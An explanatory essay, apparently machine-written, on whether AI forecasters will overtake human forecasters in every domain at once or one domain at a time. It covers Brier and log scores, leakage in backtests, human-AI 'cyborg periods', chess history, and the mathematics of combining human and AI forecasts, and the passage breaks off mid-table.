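# Whether AI overtakes human forecasters all at once or domain by domain

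## How forecasts are scored and what counts as overtaking

Forecasting here means putting a probability on a future event that someone can later check, such as a 30% chance that a central bank cuts its rate in March or a 5% chance that a ceasefire ends by June. People known as "superforecasters" earned the name through high accuracy in past tournaments. In recent years researchers have put the same kind of question to large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the models have improved quickly. People now ask when AI will overtake human forecasters. This may happen at different times for elections, share prices, epidemics and wars, sometimes years apart, rather than all at once.

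The claim "AI beats human forecasters" can't be checked unless it specifies which AI, which humans, which questions and which score. Two articles from 2026 have headlines that seem to conflict, but both can be right because they describe different contests. In July, the blogger Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), described meeting founders who reported large profits from commercial AI systems that trade against market prices on prediction markets. Two months later, Wilson (2026), writing for the forecasting website Metaculus in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten AI programs on 99 shared questions.

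### Probabilities, outcomes and scores

A forecasting question has a deadline and a rule for deciding whether the answer is Yes or No. Forecasters call that decision the resolution. One resolution is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill, since someone who gave 30% to an event that then happened may have judged the odds perfectly. Evaluators therefore average scores over many questions.

Calibration is one measure of a forecaster. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Calibration is desirable but does not measure skill on its own. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the election of a pope. Suppose there are 100 cardinals, with one question about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. Another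 gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is much more informative but less well calibrated.

The Brier score handles this case correctly. It is the squared gap between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

(*f* − *o*)²

Evaluators average the Brier score over questions, and lower is better. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the papal example, the forecaster who favored the front-runners scores about 0.0085, and the one who gave every candidate 1% scores 0.0099.

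Squaring the gap avoids a flaw in simpler rules, which can reward forecasters for exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, a forecaster who honestly answers 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who answers 5% scores 0.80. A scoring rule is "proper" if honest probabilities get the best average score, and the Brier score is proper.

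So does the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Its distinctive feature is how hard it punishes confident mistakes. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. Metaculus builds its other scores on this one. A peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everybody else's on the same question, times 100. A head-to-head score does the same for just two competitors:

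100 × ln(*p*<sub>bot</sub> / *p*<sub>human</sub>)

Each *p* is the probability that the competitor gave to what actually happened. A negative number means that the bot did worse.

Take a made-up contest between a bot and a human forecaster on three questions, the last of which surprises them both.

| Question | Outcome | Bot | Human | Bot's squared error | Human's squared error | Head-to-head score |
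|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 60% | 0.010 | 0.160 | +40.5 |
| 2 | No | 10% | 40% | 0.010 | 0.160 | +40.5 |
| 3 | Yes | 2% | 15% | 0.960 | 0.723 | −201.5 |
| Average | | | | 0.327 | 0.348 | −40.1 |

On the same forecasts, the bot wins on the Brier score, loses badly on the head-to-head score, and ties at two out of three if we count how often each competitor was on the right side of 50%. If the bot had given the third event a 10% chance instead of 2%, it would have led on both proper scores. Using only three questions exaggerates how much the choice of score matters, but the choice still matters in larger samples if one competitor is prone to rare, very confident errors.

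### Which humans and which AI

A crossover, the point at which AI accuracy passes a human group, depends heavily on the group. Published comparisons use at least six:

- The general public. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, recruited 500 people through a survey site and Facebook advertisements, gave each of them 20 questions, and scored the median answer to each question.
- A crowd of regular forecasters. Metaculus publishes a median of all its users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. It beats most of the people in it, because their individual errors partly cancel.
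- One superforecaster working alone.
- The median of several superforecasters. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 and collected about eight forecasts per question.
- A team of Pros, the proven forecasters whom Metaculus pays to set its human standard. Metaculus gives ten of them three days per question and lets them read and discuss one another's forecasts.
- A market price. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens and trades at 36 cents, traders are collectively putting the chance near 36%.

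The AI forecasters vary as much. A plain model gets the question and a prompt, and answers. A bot is a program that searches for news, has a model forecast several times and combines the answers. Metaculus's own bots run one prompt of about 30 lines five times. An ensemble combines different models or different bots. For its bot team, Metaculus takes the ten bots that did best on questions the Pros never saw. Choosing the bots that did best on the shared questions would partly select for luck on those questions.

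Comparisons between AI and human forecasters are often mismatched. When the Forecasting Research Institute, the group behind ForecastBench, compared single models with the superforecaster median, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this set one machine against a crowd. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, makes the opposite complaint in *Not So Fast*, arguing that the superforecasters in that comparison worked "largely alone" in 2024 and barely updated their forecasts, whereas real superforecasting relies on teams. The reader's objection is reasonable for single models but no longer applies when the AI entrant is itself an ensemble. Good Judgment's description is a little unfair to the study, since Karger and colleagues let the participants see one another's forecasts and talk for roughly the second half of the nine days. But Good Judgment is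 right that the 2024 participants were not competing against the AI systems of 2026.

Trend-line projections of when AI will match human forecasters are guesses, but they are useful for showing roughly how far the date moves when one of these choices changes.

The date of overtaking depends on which human group and which kind of AI system are compared. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, treated the public's median as already passed and projected parity with superforecasters in November 2026. Metaculus (2026) estimated that good scaffolding, the program around the model, is worth about nine months of model progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts plain models about six months behind specialised systems. The choice between a plain model and a specialised system therefore moves the date by half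 a year or more.

The projected overtaking date moves further when the whole test changes. Metaculus projected that its simple bots would pass its Pro forecasters around June 2027, seven months after the ForecastBench date. Metaculus writes its questions by hand and includes numeric and multiple-choice ones, while ForecastBench asks only yes-or-no questions and generates half of them automatically from data series. Metaculus also gives its bots current news, which ForecastBench's baseline models don't get.

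In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds replaced the Brier score with a "Brier Index", defined as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. The change left every ranking the same but moved their projected parity date from March to May 2027, because a trend that is linear on one scale is curved on the other.

The mix of questions also affects rankings, though less visibly. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and no insight into the coin flips scores about 0.125. One with no insight into the rare events who cuts the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better score, about 0.10. An AI that excelled at predicting rare disasters could therefore trail for years on such a test.

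Parity means that the AI's and the human group's scores are "statistically indistinguishable", as de Neufville (2026) puts it in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. This is weaker than equality, and it is easier to reach with a small sample, because an AI that is somewhat worse can still fall within the margin of error. The first report of parity will therefore usually come before the actual crossover. Matching superforecasters is also a different test from beating the market. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that a system that sees a market price and repeats it adds no information, even if it scores well.

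### Why the question has to be open

The cleanest way to test forecasters is to ask them about events that have not happened yet and wait for the outcomes. This can take months or years, so researchers often run backtests instead. They pretend that it is some past date, ask about events since then, and score the answers at once. However, information about the outcomes leaks into these backtests.

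Sometimes the answer to a question can be deduced from the fact that the question can already be graded. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a visitor from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because the visitor could not yet grade a "no". The researchers found the same flaw in real question sets, where at least 3.8% of the questions in one set and 10% in another had only one answer that could have been known by the time of grading.

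Search tools also leak later information. A search restricted to January–September 2024 returned a page dated January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. A model's official training cutoff, the date after which it should contain no information, is only approximate. Telling a model to ignore later information does not help much because, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports, models cannot reliably identify which parts of their knowledge postdate the date they are told to assume.

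A small leak makes a model look much better at forecasting than it is. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) model leakage as a pull of strength *w* from the forecast a model would make without leakage towards the true outcome, where 0 is no pull and 1 is complete recall. The leak removes a share *w*(2 − *w*) of the Brier score the model would otherwise get. For example, a model that would give 40% to an event that happened would score 0.36 without leakage. A leak of strength 0.5 raises the forecast to 70% and cuts the score by three quarters, to 0.09.

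The usual check for leakage is to see whether a model does better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie applied that kind of comparison to five leading models, using only questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so that no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still failed. Models legitimately know more about the period near their cutoff, and as that knowledge goes stale, their scores drop in a way that looks just like leakage. They prove that scores alone cannot separate skill, fresh knowledge and leakage, however many questions one adds. Separating them requires outside evidence, such as a similar model known to be free of leakage.

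Backtests may be good enough for developing a bot, but dating a crossover requires more accuracy. False alarms in the test ran as high as 0.061 Brier points, while Bastani and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by about 0.016 points a year. At that rate, a 0.061-point error could misplace the crossover by almost four years.

ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments, the main sources of data on this question, use events whose outcomes are unknown when the forecast is made, so the answers can't leak to the bots. But a bot that can find the crowd's forecast online can still match the crowd by copying it, which is why Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots.

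### One crossover or many

With those choices fixed, the two hypotheses can be stated exactly for one human group, one type of AI entrant and one scoring rule. For each domain *d*, let *t<sub>d</sub>* be the date from which the AI is and stays more accurate than the human group on new questions in that domain.

- Single crossover: the dates *t<sub>d</sub>* fall close together, within about a year, so that one date describes them all.
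- Domain-specific crossovers: the dates lie years apart, in an order that reflects lasting differences between domains, and some domains may have no such date at all.

"About a year" is a judgement call, but some threshold is necessary, because no one expects every domain to cross on the same afternoon.

If AI overtakes human forecasters all at once, a new generation of models should gain on humans in every domain at roughly the same time, and a domain that lags in one round should often have caught up by the next. If AI overtakes them domain by domain, the same domains should keep lagging over several rounds and for models from several developers, and AI could be ahead on the overall average while humans kept a clear lead in some domains.

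The time between crossovers depends on how fast AI improves as well as how far it trails in each domain today. Suppose AI trails human forecasters by 0.02 Brier points in one domain and 0.04 in another, and gains 0.016 a year in both. The crossovers would come 15 months apart. If AI improved twice as fast, they would come seven and a half months apart, which counts as a single crossover by the definition above. Fast enough progress would bring the crossovers close together even if some domains are much harder for AI than others, unless progress stalls in the harder ones.

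A related proposal is that each domain passes through three stages, in which the best forecasts come first from humans alone, then from humans and AI together, and finally from AI alone. This describes what happens before and after a crossover, and it could hold whether or not all domains cross over at the same time.

When 100 questions are split among ten subjects, each subject has only about ten, so one surprising outcome can change whether humans or AI score better, as the third question did in the worked example. By chance, AI will then seem ahead in some subjects and behind in others even if the true gap is the same everywhere. A lag in one subject is therefore evidence for domain-by-domain overtaking only if it recurs on new questions.

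## One sequence of stages or many

The proposal that each domain passes through its own stages comes from *Cyborg Periods*, a post on the forum LessWrong by Kulveit and Hadshar (2023). They argue that "the AI transition" is too coarse for most questions of strategy, because AI will probably overtake humans at different times in different domains. They wanted to know which kinds of automation could make the world safer or more dangerous, so the domains they discuss include AI research, persuasion and military strategy. They don't list forecasting, but they make the claim about skills in general.

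They call the three stages the human period, the cyborg period and the AI period. AI may already help a little in the human period. In the cyborg period, teams of people and AI do best because the two have different strengths and weaknesses. By the AI period, people contribute nothing or make the result worse. A typical domain therefore has two transitions, one into the cyborg period and one out of it.

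In 2023, Kulveit and Hadshar thought that global supply chains had been in a cyborg period for decades, and that visual art, coding and trading were arguably in one. They thought chess and go had already passed through theirs, while leading a company was still in the human period. These judgements were not based on measurements, and coding and trading in particular may have moved to a later period since.

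The post also allows that some domains might never reach an AI period, that some might pass through the cyborg period very quickly and others might skip it, and that it might be better to divide domains into sub-domains that advance at different speeds. With these allowances, almost any history would fit the scheme. Only the claim that the dates differ from domain to domain could clearly turn out wrong, and the post qualifies even that by accepting that the dates are not independent of each other.

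### The budget test

It isn't obvious how to tell which stage a domain is in. One possible objection to the idea of an AI period is that a person working with an AI can always accept its answer, and so should never do worse than the AI alone. Tomáš Gavenčiak, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on the post that listening to the human lowers the team's performance if the human's advice is much worse than the AI's 99.9% of the time and nobody can reliably pick out the other 0.1%.

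Gavenčiak suggested asking how one would best divide a fixed budget, say $1,000 for a project, between human and AI labour.

| Stage | Who does best | Examples from 2023 | Best use of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human period | Humans | Alignment research, high-level organisational decisions | All on human labour |
| Cyborg period | Human-AI teams | Visual art, programming, trading | Some on each, even if the price of either changed tenfold |
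| AI period | AI, with humans adding nothing | Chess, go, shogi | All on AI |

This test can give a different answer from a simple comparison of accuracy. Suppose a company has $1,000 to spend on forecasting, and spending $500 on AI forecasts gets it a Brier score of 0.150. If it spends the other $500 on a superforecaster who corrects the AI's output, the score improves to 0.145. If it spends the $500 on more searches and model runs instead, the score improves to 0.140. The superforecaster makes the AI's forecasts better, but the company should still spend all of its money on AI. If superforecasters charged a tenth as much, hiring one might be worthwhile, so the end of the cyborg period depends partly on price.

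Gavenčiak admits that the definition is not well formalised. Artists already use some weak AI tools, so someone has to draw an artificial line around the core of the work. It is also unclear how to count people who only tell an AI what they want. But one could use the test to track the share of spending that goes to AI in fields such as quantitative trading.

### What happened in chess

Chess is a useful test of the scheme because its results are public and its history is long. In 1985 Garry Kasparov, who became world champion later that year, played thirty-two chess computers at once and won every game, as he recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). Twelve years later he lost a six-game match to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, 3½ to 2½. Three matches between leading players and computers in 2002 and 2003 ended in draws. Programs on ordinary desktop machines then won decisively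 in 2005 and 2006, the second time against the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. Kasparov thinks the matches were interesting only between 1994 and 2004, because the computers were too weak before that and too strong afterwards.

Kasparov had promoted "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess program, or engine, during the game. Freestyle chess went further and allowed any mixture of people and machines. In 2005 the website Playchess held a freestyle tournament with substantial prize money, and several groups of grandmasters entered with several computers each. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong human player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill in directing the machines, which he thought outweighed the grandmasters' better understanding of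 chess and other entrants' greater computing power.

The defeat of Hydra is good evidence for a cyborg period, even under the budget test. If a person with a laptop could beat a specialised supercomputer, then money spent on the person was worth more than the same money spent on extra hardware.

The dates also show that the crossover, when AI passes unaided humans, came in the middle of the cyborg period and is separate from both transitions in the scheme. In 2005 chess engines were already beating the best unaided players, but human-engine teams were still beating engines. If forecasting follows the same pattern, AI could pass the superforecasters and still forecast better with their help.

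It is harder to say whether the cyborg period in chess has ended, and if so, when. A reader of *Cyborg Periods* cited an online discussion suggesting that human-engine teams still beat engines at correspondence chess, where players use engines and a game can last for months. A defender of the post answered that the discussion relied on a 2016 interview. Ratings are also a poor guide, because engine tournaments usually give every program the same hardware, and teams and engines earn their ratings against different opponents. In another version of the budget test, the defender guessed that a million dollars of extra computing power would help an engine more than the best human partner could.

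The reader was not satisfied and asked for clear evidence that humans contribute nothing, which was fair because the answer had been a guess and nobody in the exchange cited an experiment. Such evidence is hard to get because most top-level correspondence games now end in draws. If both sides play almost perfectly, a human who adds a little gets the same result as one who adds nothing. Chess has probably reached the AI period for practical purposes, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that engines beat unaided humans.

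A case in medicine resembles chess in 2005. Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, describe work with the Mayo Clinic on predicting the risk that transplant patients will be readmitted to hospital. An algorithm alone did much better than even the best human expert, but a model that combined it with experts' intuition did better still.

Other fields may have no such stage. Fortune (2025) reports a growing body of research in which AI does best on its own, and adds that a team's success depends heavily on how the people and the AI work together. A badly designed team can therefore make a domain look as if it has reached the AI period when it hasn't.

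### The case for a single sequence

AI passed the best human players at go about ten years after it did so at chess, but engineers had built separate machines for the two games. Progress in chess engines did little for go, and AlphaGo, which mastered go, could do nothing else. Today a few general-purpose language models serve almost every domain. The same model can run a bot that forecasts elections and another that forecasts epidemics, and both can switch to a better version on the day its developer releases it. On this view, the history of board games is a poor guide, and we should expect a single sequence.

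Benchmark scores give this view some support. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a "general factor" behind all of them. Researchers now look for a general factor in AI models by finding the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. If the benchmarks measured unrelated skills, no single sum would capture much of that variation.

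A single sum of benchmark scores captures much of the variation in performance between AI models. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the share at about half. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, finds 79% across twelve benchmarks. The figure for tests of human ability is usually 40–60%, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Models that rank high in one subject also tend to rank high in others. When Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models, the median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

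Part of this agreement comes from mixing old and new models. If separate teams improved two unrelated skills every year, the scores for those skills would still be almost perfectly correlated across ten years of models. Zhu tried to correct for this by removing the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. The general factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common then fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from zero to more than 30 percentage points.

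Epoch AI distinguishes two reasons AI's scores might rise together. In a "deep" world, a single ability drives all the scores. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, so the distinction matters less for the timing of crossovers, but it does affect whether scores will keep rising together. In the deep world, AI should get better at forecasting obscure subjects that nobody has trained it on, while in the contingent world its forecasting could fall behind for years on subjects that no developer or customer cares about.

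Epoch AI's data shows some signs of the contingent world. After the general factor, the next largest pattern was that some models were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the "Claudiness" in the title. Epoch AI takes this as a sign of Anthropic's priorities. The pattern is only borderline significant, though, and a weakness in one company's models doesn't show that a domain is hard for AI in general.

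Krakauer reports a larger change over time. The general factor's share fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering. But the first figure is based on eight models and the second on four, so the fall is weak evidence. Zhu has far more data and finds a modest departure from a single factor. A simple average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation on four benchmarks of paid work and computer tasks, and a three-factor description explained 81%, though the simple average did better under some statistical methods.

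### How both can be true

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one overall score, shows how a common trend can produce many different crossover dates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model with capability *C* gets the following score on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

*D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals *D* scores 50%. The researchers estimated capability, *D* and *α* from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model and say they chose one for simplicity, but the formula predicts most scores fairly well.

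Now suppose that a human group scores *h* on the same benchmark. Rearranging the formula gives the capability *H* at which AI draws level with the group:

*H* = *D* + ln(*h* / (1 − *h*)) / *α*

If two hypothetical benchmarks have the same difficulty and a slope of 2, but humans score 50% on one and 90% on the other, the thresholds for matching humans are 1.1 units apart. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, so AI would pass humans on the second benchmark two years after the first. This gap appears even though a single number describes the AI completely and rises at a steady rate.

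A strong general factor is therefore weak evidence for a single crossover, because it describes how AI models differ from one another and does not measure how good humans are at each task. Models have passed graduate-level science tests while failing visual puzzles that most people find easy. Even if the general factor explained all of the variation between models, the crossovers on different tasks could be decades apart.

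Individual models also depart from the common trend. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives the model of that name a score of 152 on the index, where GPT-5 scores 150. That was the second-highest score when the model was released in November 2025, but it solved only 14% of a set of chess puzzles. An OpenAI model from the month before, with an overall score of 151, solved 48%.

The record score on the index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 162 in June 2026, according to Epoch AI, or about 15 points a year. At that rate, every crossover would fall within one year only if all the human thresholds were within about 15 points of each other. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, and GPT-5 are 20 points apart.

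Human skills are unlikely to all fit into so narrow a band. The subjects within forecasting are more likely to, because they involve much of the same work. Forecasters of elections and epidemics both have to find the relevant news, look up how often similar events have happened, and estimate a probability from what they learn. But benchmark studies can't yet settle whether these subjects do fit. Zhu's twelve benchmarks include no test of forecasting, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) lists forecasting among the areas covered by benchmarks that Epoch added only in June 2026.

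Even if AI follows a common trend across domains, the cyborg period could also last longer in some domains than in others. AI could pass human forecasters on elections and epidemics on the same day, and epidemiologists could still keep improving its epidemic forecasts for years if they knew things about outbreaks that it couldn't find out.

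## When a human still improves an AI forecast

A human can be less accurate than an AI and still improve its forecasts. Suppose the best possible answer to a question is 60%, and an AI forecasts 50% while a human forecasts 75%. The human is further off, but moving the AI's forecast two fifths of the way towards the human's would bring it to 60%. If the human had forecast 40%, any move towards the human would have made the AI's forecast worse. How much a human can improve an AI's forecasts therefore depends on how large the human's errors are and how often the two err in the same direction.

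*The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969) found that a weighted combination of two sets of airline passenger forecasts could have a lower average squared error than either set. Its method for choosing the weights applies equally well to a human and an AI.

### The condition for a human to help

The typical size of the AI's errors is *a* and that of the human's errors is *h*, each calculated as the square root of the average squared error. On yes-or-no questions, *a*² is the AI's Brier score, so an AI that scores 0.16 has an *a* of 0.4. The error correlation, *ρ*, measures how much the two tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions, from 0 (unrelated errors) to 1 (an identical pattern).

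If the human's forecast gets a weight of *w* and the AI's gets the remaining 1 − *w*, the combined error is *w* times the human's error plus 1 − *w* times the AI's. Squaring this and averaging over questions gives:

combined squared error = *w*²*h*² + (1 − *w*)²*a*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*ρah*

The last term is the cost of shared mistakes. At the best weight, a small change in *w* makes no difference to the total, so the slope is zero:

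*wh*² − (1 − *w*)*a*² + (1 − 2*w*)*ρah* = 0

Solving for *w* gives the best weight on the human:

*w* = (*a*² − *ρah*) / (*a*² + *h*² − 2*ρah*)

The bottom of the fraction is the average squared gap between the two forecasts, which is positive unless they always agree. The human therefore deserves a positive weight only if *a*² is greater than *ρah*, which means:

*a*/*h* > *ρ*

To see why, suppose the AI's forecast is 10 points too high. The human's forecast is then too high by 10 × *ρh*/*a* points on average. When *a*/*h* is below *ρ*, that is more than 10 points. The human then tends to err in the same direction as the AI but by more, so moving the AI's forecast towards the human's tends to increase its error.

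With the roles swapped, the AI improves the human's forecasts only if *h*/*a* is greater than *ρ*, which means *a*/*h* is less than 1/*ρ*. The cyborg period, when both contribute, therefore lasts while *a*/*h* falls from 1/*ρ* to *ρ*. If *ρ* is 0.8, it starts when the AI's errors are 1.25 times as large as the human's and ends when the human's are 1.25 times as large as the AI's. The crossover happens during this period, when the errors are the same size.

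### How long the cyborg period lasts

Suppose that *a*/*h* falls at a steady rate *g* each year. It then takes ln(1/*ρ*)/*g* years to fall from 1/*ρ* to 1, and the same time again to fall from 1 to *ρ*. The cyborg period lasts:

2 ln(1/*ρ*) / *g* years

With *g* = 0.2, the AI's errors shrink by about 18% a year relative to the human's. At that rate, the period lasts 2.2 years if *ρ* is 0.8 and 6.9 years if *ρ* is 0.5.

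These figures assume that someone uses the best weights. A plain average of the two forecasts has a squared error of (*a*² + *h*² + 2*ρah*)/4, which is lower than the AI's own only while *h*/*a* is less than √(3 + *ρ*²) − *ρ*. If *ρ* is 0.8, averaging stops helping once the human's errors are about 1.11 times the AI's, compared with 1.25 times under the best weights. The table shows how much the result depends on the correlation, but its figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real domain.

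| Error correlation *ρ* | Largest *h*/*a* at which the human helps, with best weights | The same, with a plain average | Length of cyborg period if *g* = 0.2 | Cut in squared error at the crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.5 years | 2.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 2.2 years | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.30 | 6.9 years | 25% |
| 0.2 | 5.00 | 1.54 | 16.1 years | 40% |

The human's contribution also becomes very small well before it reaches zero. When *ρ* is 0.8 and the human's errors are 1.2 times the AI's, the best weight on the human forecast is about 8%. Adding the human forecast at that weight cuts the squared error by only 0.3%, an improvement few organisations would pay a forecaster for.

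### How far to trust the formula

The calculation assumes that neither forecaster is biased, that someone knows the right weights, and that the correlation and the rate of progress stay the same, but any of these assumptions can be wrong.

Bias is the easiest problem to deal with, because anyone with a record of past forecasts can correct for it. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, gives the standard result that a combined forecast is unbiased if the individual forecasts are unbiased and the spread of their errors is stable over time.

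The weights are harder to know, because forecasters have to estimate them from past errors and a short record gives poor estimates. Timmermann's *Forecast Combinations* (2006) notes that simple combinations that ignore error correlations often beat more refined ones that try to estimate the best weights. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) was still trying to explain it. The problem is worse with AI, because a new model can make the old record obsolete within months. The plain-average column may therefore be more realistic.

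The formula also makes the best weight on the human negative once *a*/*h* drops below *ρ*. Forecasters usually replace negative weights with zero, but Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) show in *Too similar to combine?* that this isn't optimal. If the human's errors are 1.5 times the AI's and *ρ* is 0.8, moving the AI's forecast slightly away from the human's would cut its squared error by almost 5%. So in principle the human's forecast is still informative after the cyborg period ends, but only as a sign of which way the AI has probably erred. Using it this way is justified only with a very reliable estimate of *ρ*.

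The rate of progress in the example is probably too high for general forecasting. Bastani and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by 0.016 Brier points a year, which would give a *g* of about 0.09 for a model that scores 0.10. All the periods in the table would then be more than twice as long.

Progress can't continue at a steady rate forever either, because some of every forecaster's error comes from unpredictable events. These events also raise the correlation between human and AI errors. Suppose a human and an AI both have a Brier score of 0.16, of which 0.12 comes from unpredictable outcomes and 0.04 from their own mistakes. Even if those mistakes are unrelated, *ρ* is 0.12/0.16, or 0.75. But the AI's errors can't shrink below the unpredictable part, so *a*/*h* never falls below *ρ* and the human never quite stops helping. A high correlation on yes-or-no questions therefore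 doesn't by itself show that the cyborg period will be short.

### Measured correlations

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, measured the error correlation between human forecasters and OpenAI's GPT-5 models. One of their two data sets contained predictions of effect sizes in 43 social science experiments run between 2016 and 2022. The correlation there was 0.216. The AI's average squared error was 0.0285 and the humans' was 0.0104, so *a*/*h*, the ratio of their square roots, was about 1.66. That is well inside the cyborg period, which at this correlation would start when *a*/*h* fell to 4.6.

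The formula gives the AI a weight of about 21%, which would cut the humans' squared error by about 14%. However, the human forecasts were badly scaled, and rescaling them to fit the results halved their squared error to 0.00524. Adding the AI by a cautious method then cut the error by less than 3%, to 0.00510, so most of the apparent benefit of adding the AI was available from rescaling alone. The AI may also have seen some of the results in training, since the experiments were several years old.

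On questions from ForecastBench, Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.963. This is above *a*/*h*, which was 0.94, and would mean that the humans already had nothing to add. But the squared errors were 0.514 for the humans and 0.451 for the AI, both much worse than always answering 50%. Errors this large suggest a problem with the data or how the researchers processed it, so the correlation is weak evidence about human forecasters.

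The researchers also tried to make the AI's errors less like the humans' by changing its instructions, for example by telling it to argue against the obvious view. Only one attempt produced a negative correlation. In the social science data, contrarian instructions moved the correlation from 0.216 to −0.338. This version of the AI was the least accurate, with a squared error of 0.0351, but combining its forecasts with the humans' gave the lowest error of any version, 0.00490.

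### The model of Steyvers and colleagues

Correlations are easier to measure in tasks with thousands of quick answers, such as the image recognition task in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022). The researchers distorted 1,200 photographs of things such as bears, boats and ovens at four levels of noise, making 4,800 images. Each of 145 people sorted 200 images into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks, each trained on the noisy images to four different degrees, did the same task.

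In the researchers' model, every human or machine has a hidden score for each of the 16 labels. The true label scores higher on average, but random noise can give a wrong label the highest score, and this noise may be correlated between partners. The networks report a probability for every label, while a person reports only one label and a confidence rating, which the researchers treat as a rough reading of the person's hidden scores. They fit the model to images with known labels and use it to calculate the most probable label for a new image from both partners' answers.

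The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65–0.75 between two machines. A mixed pair of one person and one machine often did better than two people or two machines, even when one partner was clearly weaker. Confidence ratings helped a lot. On the noisiest images, mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the researchers combined only their labels, and 74.8% when they also used both partners' confidence and corrected for the mistakes each tended to make with particular labels.

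The Bates-Granger threshold also appears in this model. A higher correlation *ρ* between human and machine lowers the pair's accuracy only while the ratio of the weaker partner's strength to the stronger partner's is greater than *ρ*.

Steyvers and colleagues count a result as complementarity if a human-machine pair beats both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. Elsewhere the word usually means that the team beats each of its own members. Their version is closer to the budget test, since anyone who can hire a human could run a second AI instead. It is also much harder for the human to meet. Suppose two equally accurate AIs have an error correlation of 0.7, and a human's correlation with either is 0.4. By the Bates-Granger formula, adding the human improves on a single AI until the human's errors are 2.5 times as large as the AI's. But the human helps more than the second AI would only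 until the human's errors are about 1.27 times as large. The researchers likewise found that mixed pairs beat both other kinds of pair only within a fairly narrow range of differences between human and machine accuracy.

The correlation of 0.4 probably doesn't carry over to forecasting. People and neural networks process images very differently, whereas forecasters and language models draw on much of the same news and fail to predict the same events. The conditions for combining answers were also favourable, because a statistical model did the combining and had many past answers to learn from. A person who consults an AI usually has to decide case by case whether to trust their own judgment or the AI's.

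### When complementarity is impossible

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, studied this problem of whom to believe. They divide a task into types of case and allow the human's and the algorithm's average errors to differ from type to type. They prove that a team can't beat both of its members if any of the following holds:

- Each member's error is the same for every type of case.
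- One member is at least as good as the other on every type.
- The team gives the human the same weight on every type.

In a made-up example, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. Patients fall into two equally common types, and the combined grade gives the doctor's grade a weight of 25% for type 1 and 75% for type 2.

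| | Doctor | Algorithm | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar strengths: type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
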